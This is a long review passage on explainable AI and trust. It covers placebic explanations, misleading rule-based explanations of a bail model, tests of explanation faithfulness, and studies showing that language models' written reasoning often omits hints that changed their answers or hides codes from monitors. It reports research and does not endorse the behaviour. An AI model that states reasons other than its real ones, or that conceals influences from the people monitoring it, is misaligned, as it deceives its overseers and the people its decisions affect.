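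People can also base their trust in a system on its record. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that the accuracy people observed affected their trust in a model, and could change the effect of the accuracy figure they had been told. This trust has a good chance of being warranted, because a worse model would usually have a worse record. But a loan officer, who sees many cases, can judge the record better than an applicant, who sees one.

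A test supports trust only in the contract that it measures. A certificate is useful only if it is hard to get, because people would learn nothing from the approval of an agency that approved every system it examined.

Unlike a track record, an explanation can support what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, in which a person understands how the system actually reasons and finds that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. An explanation might reveal, for example, that a text classifier is counting commas even though it does well on the test set. Intrinsic trust requires some idea of what good reasoning looks like, so a layperson who has none for a difficult medical task can't gain such trust from even the simplest decision tree. Doctors and auditors are therefore more promising audiences than patients, though nobody needs training to object to a model that uses a defendant's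 race.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

There is some evidence that an explanation can persuade people even if it is empty or misleading. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the most famous example, an experiment that predates explainable AI. A researcher approached 120 people at a library copying machine and asked to go first, giving some no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush) and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason and 94 per cent with the real one. For twenty pages, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 per cent.

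Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, shows that the data from this experiment give little support to the popular conclusion that almost any reason will do. Across all 120 people, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The difference for five pages is larger, at 33 points with a standard error of 14, but it is one of many comparisons the researchers could have emphasised. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated parts of the experiment with 42 and 96 people and did not get the same result. In another of her studies, people were less willing to help somebody who didn't want to wait than somebody who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

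Gelman claims only that the data are too noisy to establish the effect, not that it is unreal. The twenty-page request is the better analogy for high-stakes decisions because agreeing to it inconvenienced people more. The empty reason made no difference to whether people agreed to that request.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones, which covered calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

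Two of the ten people who got no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

These groups are too small to show that empty explanations work as well as real ones. One of the empty explanations also wasn't quite empty, since it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them. Still, Eiband and colleagues usefully recommend that later studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an explanation's content made the difference or whether having any explanation was enough.

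Some uninformative explanations fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful to the system. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when they saw these explanations than when they saw none.

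Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, chose a higher-stakes task, deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. They first showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted included were past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. Because the model consisted of if-then rules, people could read it directly.

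The researchers also wrote an algorithm that produced three explanations of the model. Each explanation was itself a set of rules and gave the same prediction as the model for at least 97 per cent of defendants. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
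|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 10 and 70 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' comments confirm that race and gender mattered to them. So these students, unlike people who respond to an empty "because", paid attention to what the explanation contained. It misled them because it left out race and gender, which they most needed to know about. It could still match the model's predictions because other facts about the defendants were correlated with race and gender, and rules about those facts could stand in for rules about race and gender.

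Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately searched for explanations that would look acceptable. Their experiment shows how a company with something to hide could mislead people, but it is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary method would do so by accident. To test a remedy, they let the six remaining students ask for different explanations, including how the model treated each race. Only one of them trusted the model, which is encouraging, but six people are far too few to rely on. Technical knowledge may not protect people much either, since Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models.

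### Fewer appeals against a court's decision

A larger and more recent experiment supports the second premise. According to a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read neither.

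On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation. These changes are substantial, but people who read an explanation were still close to neutral about the process and, on average, still leaned towards appealing.

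Studying only people who had lost was sensible, because people who win may not need much persuading. In an experiment by Pfeuffer and colleagues with 929 people, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether participants trusted an AI that allocates resources and thought it fair.

The Dublin result may mean that explanations help people accept decisions that deserve acceptance. A person who has rightly lost a case gains nothing by paying for a hopeless appeal. The researchers also found that explanations worked mostly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link with trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, argues that an explanation shows people that the court takes their concerns seriously. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, likewise found that people see public decisions as fairer when they come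 with reasons.

The other reading is that explanations discourage people from challenging wrong decisions. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let people contest a ruling, correcting errors and respecting their dignity. An explanation could make people feel respected while leaving more errors uncorrected.

Average scores can't show whether explanations help people recognize wrong decisions or just discourage everyone from appealing. If 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation, there will be 50 appeals, 10 of them by people who should have won. Now say that explanations reduce the total to 40. If they discourage everyone equally, only 8 of the people who should have won will appeal. If they help people see whether the decision was sound, 18 of those 20 might appeal, along with 22 of the other 80.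 Both cases produce 40 appeals, but compared with giving no explanation, two fewer of the people who should have won appeal in the first case and eight more do in the second.

To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to compare people who lost correctly decided cases with people who lost wrongly decided ones. Their participants also could not easily notice a mistake, because they were imagining the case. A real litigant who read that the AI had relied on a debt being unpaid might know that they had paid it.

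### Making a bad system look worse

Explanations produce warranted trust only if they make an untrustworthy system look worse than a trustworthy one. Evidence that they raise trust is therefore not enough. The invented scores below illustrate this for two ways of explaining a good bail model and a bad one.

| | Trust in the good model | Trust in the bad model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
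| Explanation A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In an experiment with only the good model, A and B would look equally successful. With only the bad model, A would look better if the researchers treated more trust as a better result. Researchers need to test both models to show that B helps people while A only reassures them.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test of whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust in a system, change how good the system really is, and measure their trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. To find out what the explanation contributes, they would also have to run the test without one, because people may notice from the outputs alone that a system has got worse. Following Eiband and colleagues, they should add a group that sees empty explanations.

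The participants also need something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing bad happens to them if the model is wrong. The same problem arises when participants choose lunch for an imaginary mother or decide an imaginary court case. Researchers could pay people for good decisions and record what they do as well as what they say.

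The bail experiment comes close to this design but tested only a bad model. If Lakkaraju and Bastani had added a good one, which did rely on past jail terms and missed court dates, the explanation that persuaded 88 per cent of students would have fitted it well. If a method can return the same explanation for both models, even the most careful reader can't tell them apart, so the requirement applies to the method as much as to the reader. Researchers should therefore produce both explanations with the same method, rather than write a suitable one for each model by hand.

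An explanation can also make a good system look bad. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Whether the explanations misled them depends on the contract, meaning what the system is trusted to do. If the contract is to classify these images correctly, they were misled. If it is also to work on new images, their doubts could be warranted, because a system that gets the right answers for strange reasons may fail there. Researchers who compare a good system with a bad one therefore have to state the contract before they can decide which is which.

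## Whether the explanation is true of the system

The explanation that persuaded the most law students to accept the bail model matched nearly all of its predictions but left out the model's use of race and gender. Finding this omission required comparing the explanation with the model, which is difficult when the model is opaque.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of what the system computed. It differs from plausibility, which is how right the explanation sounds, and from the correctness of the output. Suppose the invented bank switches to an opaque model, which correctly refuses an applicant who would have defaulted. If the model based the refusal on the applicant's postcode, a letter citing the applicant's debts would be plausible but unfaithful. A letter citing the postcode would be faithful and much more useful to anyone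 checking the bank, even though most people would think the postcode a bad reason.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions. They wrote them for language models, but the conditions make sense for other systems too:

- Causal relevance: each stated reason makes a difference, so replacing it with its opposite would change the output.
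- Causal dependence: the output really comes from the stated reasons, and the model did not settle it some other way.
- Completeness: the account includes every factor that was critical to the output.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that one of them, soundness, is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly. The second view is more useful for high-stakes decisions, because a true explanation of a bad model describes its bad reasoning, and people looking for faults need to see that reasoning.

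An explanation can be complete without listing every calculation. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) describe a trade-off in which explanations become easier to grasp as they leave more out. An explanation can omit most of the computation and still be faithful, as long as the omitted parts made little difference.

### Testing an explanation without an answer key

Anyone can check an explanation of the bank's original formula against the formula itself, but they usually have no such reference for an opaque model, because if they already knew the right explanation, they would not need a method to find it. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers have developed several indirect tests instead.

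The most obvious way to test a feature attribution is to replace the inputs it ranks highest with neutral values, run the model again, and check whether the output changes more than it does after replacing randomly chosen inputs. For the applicant refused under the bank's original formula, replacing any one input with the reference applicant's value changes the score by exactly the size of that input's attribution.

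That agreement depends on the formula being simple. Take the version in which the bank also subtracts 0.6 when income is below 45 and debt is above 12:

| Input | Shapley attribution | Change in score when replaced alone |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.1 | +1.4 |
| Debt | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Years in the job | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The Shapley values rank job tenure above debt, and the removal test reverses that order. Both sets of numbers are right, because replacing either income or debt removes the whole penalty, whereas the Shapley calculation splits the penalty between them. So a method can fail a removal test just because the test defines importance differently. Removal can also produce a case unlike anything in the training data, such as an image with a grey square in the middle, and the model's output for that case may be poor evidence of how it handled the original.

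Another test randomises the model's weights. It is best known for its use on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues made several kinds of saliency map for trained networks and for networks with the same architecture but random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its maps should look different. According to Schuster and Boge, they looked strikingly similar. A map that mainly traces the outlines in a photograph would look much the same for both networks, and it would look plausible because the outlines are there, whatever the network does with them.

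This test can reveal that a method is bad, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. If the map changes, it depends on the weights somehow, though not necessarily in the right way. Other checks work on the same principle. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which adding a constant to the input data made several kinds of saliency map go wrong without changing the network's prediction. They also cite an example of Rudin's in which nearly the same map accompanied two very different predictions.

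Researchers can also compare explanation methods with one another, as Krishna and colleagues did in 2022. Such studies have found that SHAP and LIME rarely agree. That is worrying for a bank that has to choose between them, but both can be right about the bank's formula because they answer different questions. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference applicant, so if both have been in their jobs for 1 year, the Shapley value for job tenure is zero. LIME estimates how the score responds to changes near the applicant, so it would report that each extra year adds 0.5.

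### Consistency as a substitute

Schuster and Boge propose judging explanations by their robustness, since there is no known correct explanation to check them against. They first consider each method on its own, and expect it to give similar explanations for similar models or cases and different explanations for different ones. They then compare methods that share a goal, which should agree when applied to the same model or case and disagree when applied to different ones. The idea comes from experimental science, where a result is more credible if several techniques with different weaknesses all produce it.

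Existing methods do poorly by this standard. Schuster and Boge report a comparison of many methods in which none fully met even the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. Methods that use the network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in the input) did better than those that use only inputs and outputs. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee truth, and they leave it to later experiments to find out how far methods that meet the criteria tend to be right.

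Another difficulty with the criteria is deciding when two models are similar. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing the models' outputs is usually enough. But a bail model that uses race and another that uses facts correlated with race might give almost the same outputs. A faithful method should explain them differently, yet a criterion based on outputs would count this difference against the method. Schuster and Boge allow that some comparisons may need to take the models' architecture into account, and questions about discrimination usually seem to require this.

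A developer can test an explanation method by planting a known cause in the training data. For example, the developer can add a column to the records of past loans, make the outcomes depend on that column, and train a model on the result. After confirming that the model relies on the column, the developer checks whether the column appears in the explanation. But a planted cause is usually strong and simple, so a method that finds it may still miss a weak cause that nobody suspected.

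The most direct test is to intervene inside the model. A researcher looks for the activations that correspond to a stated reason, alters them, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Barez and colleagues consider this the best way to validate an explanation, but describe serious obstacles. A network spreads its computation over many components, so an alteration can have side effects. The most precise techniques are hard to apply to large models, and less demanding ones mostly find correlations.

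Researchers showed several years ago that a dishonest developer can build a harmful model that looks harmless when popular methods are used to explain it. An auditor should therefore not rely on the audited company's own explanations.

### Accurate explanations that readers misread

In 2025, some of the researchers who developed explanation cards showed that feature attributions for single cases are informative only if the model is simple enough. Even an exact attribution may tell the reader almost nothing about how a complex model behaves. This problem is separate from the complaint that LIME or SHAP approximates badly.

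Günther and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because it covers only a 32-year-old applicant with a $50,000 income and a $14,000 balance.

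Their remedy, published in October 2026, is an explanation card. The provider, who has access to the model, works out how far the explanation holds and prints this beside it in plain language. On one card, for a model trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and raise the savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice stays valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might alter the decision. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with such a region of stability, and uninformative if there is no stable region around either the applicant or the counterfactual. The provider has to include the region's size on the card because the region might be tiny.

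They designed another card for SHAP. In their example, a doctor sees a plot in which age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient, and the values for other patients rise towards zero by age 53. For some models, the predicted risk of heart disease would fall if this patient were older, although the doctor could easily read the plot as showing that it would rise. Changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age does not show this. To make the card, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age while holding everything else fixed, and draws a band around the resulting changes in prediction. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age.

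The cards are a good idea because they put the burden of interpretation on the party that can examine the model. But the loan example is easy because it describes a decision tree, whose thresholds a provider can read directly. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstanding, and they admit that the SHAP card is rather technical. An applicant also has to take the bank's word that the card is accurate.

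### A language model's stated reasons

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text looks like an explanation, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues used another language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and found that 21.7 per cent relied on the written reasoning as a true account of how the model worked. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

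The standard test of whether a model's explanation is true of the system is to add something to the prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the bias favoured wrong answers, the models produced detailed justifications for them, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 per cent.

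Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length, by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

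In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without help, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favoured it or that it appeared in a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had a language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 such cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size did not predict it.

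These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, which look much worse, because Young's hints were more explicit. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent on them. The rate also depends heavily on the judge. A procedure that began with a keyword search put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For the hint about the professor, it gave 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from the language-model judge. A model that mentions the professor but claims to have worked out the answer independently would pass the keyword search, but should fail if the judge checks whether the answer depended on the hint. Some answer changes may also have been unrelated to the hint, and reasoning that did not mention it in those cases would be accurate.

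Young's most important finding for decisions about people is that the models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though they may simply have kept their answers short. Either way, if a bank passes on only the final answer, the applicant may learn nothing about an influence that the bank could have found in the reasoning.

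Planted hints reveal only one kind of failure, and models also contradict themselves without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and argue for each answer. Another common failure is correcting an error without acknowledging it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but uses the correct value of 13 in a later step, so the written steps do not lead to its correct answer.

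Researchers have found other failures by examining a model's internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked how it had found the answer, its response described the standard method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues regard such an explanation as incomplete rather than false, and as usable after validation. They consider an explanation actively misleading when a hint produced the answer but the text attributes it to something else.

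Another test is to edit the reasoning. If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used that step. In one example, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12". But the model may have used the line originally and still had other ways to reach the answer without it. If the answer does change, the unnatural wording of the edited text may have caused the change.

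*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches the tests to three kinds of failure. Hints catch reasoning a model makes up to fit an answer it has already chosen. Deleting or altering steps catches text that gives the model room to compute but doesn't reflect the computation. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning catches hidden codes, since performance should drop if the exact words carried information. No single test catches all three, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set.

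Developers report mixed results for their 2026 models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, the model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the more powerful models. The companies measure different things, so these reports can't establish whose models' reasoning is most faithful.

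### Evidence without a complete account

Stated reasoning can be worth reading even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from several leading AI companies, argues that monitoring this reasoning is valuable although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Monitorability is a different standard from faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* examines whether an observer can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as reliance on a hint, which depends on the observer as well as the model.

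Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much models' explanations of their own answers help an observer. They object that hint tests lose their value as models improve, because stronger models fall for fewer hints. (Hints still changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers in Young's models, so the test has some life in it.) In their experiment, a model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar real case that differs in one or two respects. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

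(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains information that another model cannot supply.

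Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observing models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

This is good evidence that stated reasons are informative, but an explanation can help predict a model's outputs without identifying what causes them. The false bail explanations would have helped an observer predict the model's output for most defendants, but would have failed for defendants who differed only in race. The score therefore depends on which cases the researchers choose, and an average over ordinary cases can hide the most important failure.

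The less often a model discloses what influenced it, the less a reader can infer when its reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose a manager's stray remark in the loan file sways 20 of 100 recommendations, and the model mentions the remark only when it had an effect. If the model mentions it in a quarter of those 20 cases, 15 of the 95 recommendations that don't mention it were still swayed. Finding no mention therefore lowers the chance of influence only from 20 to 16 per cent. If the model mentions it nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. A mention is worth following up in either case.

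### How much faithfulness each reason requires

Correcting a model requires a more faithful explanation than other uses do, because a developer who acts on a false account of an error's cause may change something harmless and leave the fault in place. Schuster and Boge also think that debugging requires more faithful detail, and that a user deciding whether to trust one prediction is generally better off with a simpler explanation.

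A simpler explanation is enough for trust only if it covers what the person is trusting the system to do. A judge who wants to know that a bail model ignores race needs a complete account of whether the model uses race or any proxy for it, but doesn't need the rest. A model's stated reasoning is poorly suited to this, because the judge would have to assume that factors it doesn't mention had no effect.

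People can sometimes form calibrated beliefs from a much less faithful explanation. If a system marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can examine the spot and may find a tumour there, even if the system was responding to something else. But faithfulness matters if the radiologist takes the system's apparent reasons as further evidence that it is right.

A person may need only a few true statements to correct a single decision. If a bank records an applicant's debt wrongly, the applicant needs to know which figure the bank used and whether the error changed the decision. The bank can check whether it did by running the model again with the right figure, without explaining how the model works.

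Actionability also concerns what the model does more than how it does it. A counterfactual has to be true of the model's outputs for more than one input. An applicant who plans to save for two years needs it to hold when they are two years older and their other circumstances have changed. An ordinary counterfactual leaves out whether it will still hold then, and an explanation card is meant to add that information.

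## Calibrated belief: knowing when an output is right

A loan officer may know exactly why a model recommended refusing an applicant and still not know whether to believe the recommendation. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not settle this, because sensible reasons can lead to a wrong prediction. Researchers have still hoped that explanations would help people tell which outputs are right, and have run dozens of experiments to test whether they do.

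### Confidence in a single output

A person's belief is calibrated if their confidence matches the chance that the output is right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) gives the usual test, which is that people who report 70 per cent confidence over many judgments should be right about 70 per cent of the time.

To be useful, a person's confidence in a model must be calibrated overall and also lower for the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. If a lending model is right 90 per cent of the time, an officer who is 90 per cent confident in every output is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which outputs are wrong.

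The chance that a particular output is right can be far from the model's average accuracy. Suppose that 950 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have steady careers, and the model is right about 874 of them (92 per cent). The other 50 have just changed careers, and it is right about 26 of them (52 per cent). Overall, the model is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, but for career changers its output is little better than a coin toss. The bank could measure accuracy separately for career changers if somebody thought to do so. It can't do this for every unusual combination of circumstances, because some occur only once.

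Calibrated belief concerns what a person thinks, and appropriate reliance concerns what the person then does. In a yes-or-no decision there are four possibilities:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A person can score well on this table without any insight into which outputs are right. Someone who follows every output of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time relies on it appropriately in 90 per cent of cases. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, under which people must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

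The table's classification also depends on luck. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the table classes following the advice as appropriate in one case and not in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person deferred to whichever of the two, human or AI, was more likely to be right given what the person could know. This is a fairer way to judge a loan officer, but most experiments still use the table. Luck distorts their results less when researchers average over many decisions.

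### What a flawed-looking explanation is worth

A hypothetical system is right 90 per cent of the time and explains every output. When an output is right, its explanation looks sound 95 per cent of the time. How much a reader can learn from an explanation depends on how often explanations also look sound when the output is wrong. The table compares two possibilities for 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

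| | Looks sound in 80% of wrong cases | Looks sound in 30% of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs with a flawed-looking explanation | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs with a flawed-looking explanation | 20 | 70 |
| Chance that the output is right if the explanation looks flawed | 45 / 65 = 69% | 45 / 115 = 39% |
| Chance that the output is right if the explanation looks sound | 855 / 935 = 91% | 855 / 885 = 97% |
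| Accuracy if the person reverses every output whose explanation looks flawed | 87.5% | 92.5% |

In the first column, a flawed-looking explanation is a reason for doubt, but the output is still probably right. Somebody who reversed all 65 such outputs would correct 20 errors and introduce 45. Deciding those cases afresh would help only if the person got more than 69 per cent of them right. In the second column, reversing such outputs makes sense because it corrects 70 errors and introduces 45.

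Reversing an output pays only if

P(looks flawed | wrong) / P(looks flawed | right) > p / (1 − p)

where p is the system's accuracy. With p at 90 per cent, explanations have to look flawed more than 9 times as often for wrong outputs as for right ones. The ratio is 4 in the first column and 14 in the second. For a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, it would have to exceed 99. So as systems improve, their explanations have to separate right from wrong more and more sharply before anybody should overrule an output because of one.

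An explanation helps people judge whether an output is right only if it looks different when the output is wrong. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee this. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debt wrongly, a faithful explanation will cite the wrong figure, just as it would for someone who really owed that much. To spot the error, a loan officer would need something besides the explanation, such as the applicant's bank statement.

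Checking the explanation must also take less time than redoing the task. If an officer needs twenty minutes to check an explanation and twenty minutes to assess the application from scratch, the officer gains nothing from the explanation. With a queue of applicants waiting, the officer may well do neither and accept the output.

### What happened when people saw explanations

In early experiments, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in every study it reviewed where the comparison was possible, the AI alone was more accurate than either group. Explanations could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people defer to the AI more often.

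They therefore ran an experiment with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. Participants could earn a bonus by beating the AI.

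On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. When highlights were added, accuracy was 88 per cent. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, with no significant gain from explanations. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

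Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw highlights did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that people rarely made themselves, so the highlights may not have misled them much.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports a somewhat better result from an experiment with 200 participants. Explanations that showed which features mattered led people to adopt correct advice more often, but did not change how often people kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong.

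A later study shows some of the detail that is lost in the averages. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right 75 per cent of the time, judged against answers from three car experts. Some participants also saw separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

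| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The scores in the last column rise with more information, but the middle columns suggest that this is mostly because people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right three times in four, so following it more often raised their scores. Following it every time would have given them 75 per cent, more than any group achieved.

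The fall in the share of errors people rejected was statistically clear for the separate assessments but not for the explanations. It came entirely from listings where the photograph and specification assessments agreed. Showing both assessments for those listings cut the share from 37.5 to 25 per cent. People evidently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they were hardly independent. Showing people assessments that disagreed made almost no difference to what they did.

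Explanations also take time to read. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, with the help of GPT-4 suggestions that were right 80 per cent of the time. Adding a written explanation increased the tutors' time per case from about 6 to 10 seconds, and the others' from about 7 to 12, with no significant gain in accuracy. When the suggestion was wrong, 66 per cent of the tutors' answers were wrong without an explanation and 75 per cent with one. The tutors got 52 per cent of those cases wrong even without AI, so the cases were already hard. Each person saw only four wrong suggestions with each version of the interface, so these percentages are rough.

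These participants had little at stake, and most were not experts. Doctors reading scans might do better, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. The small gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

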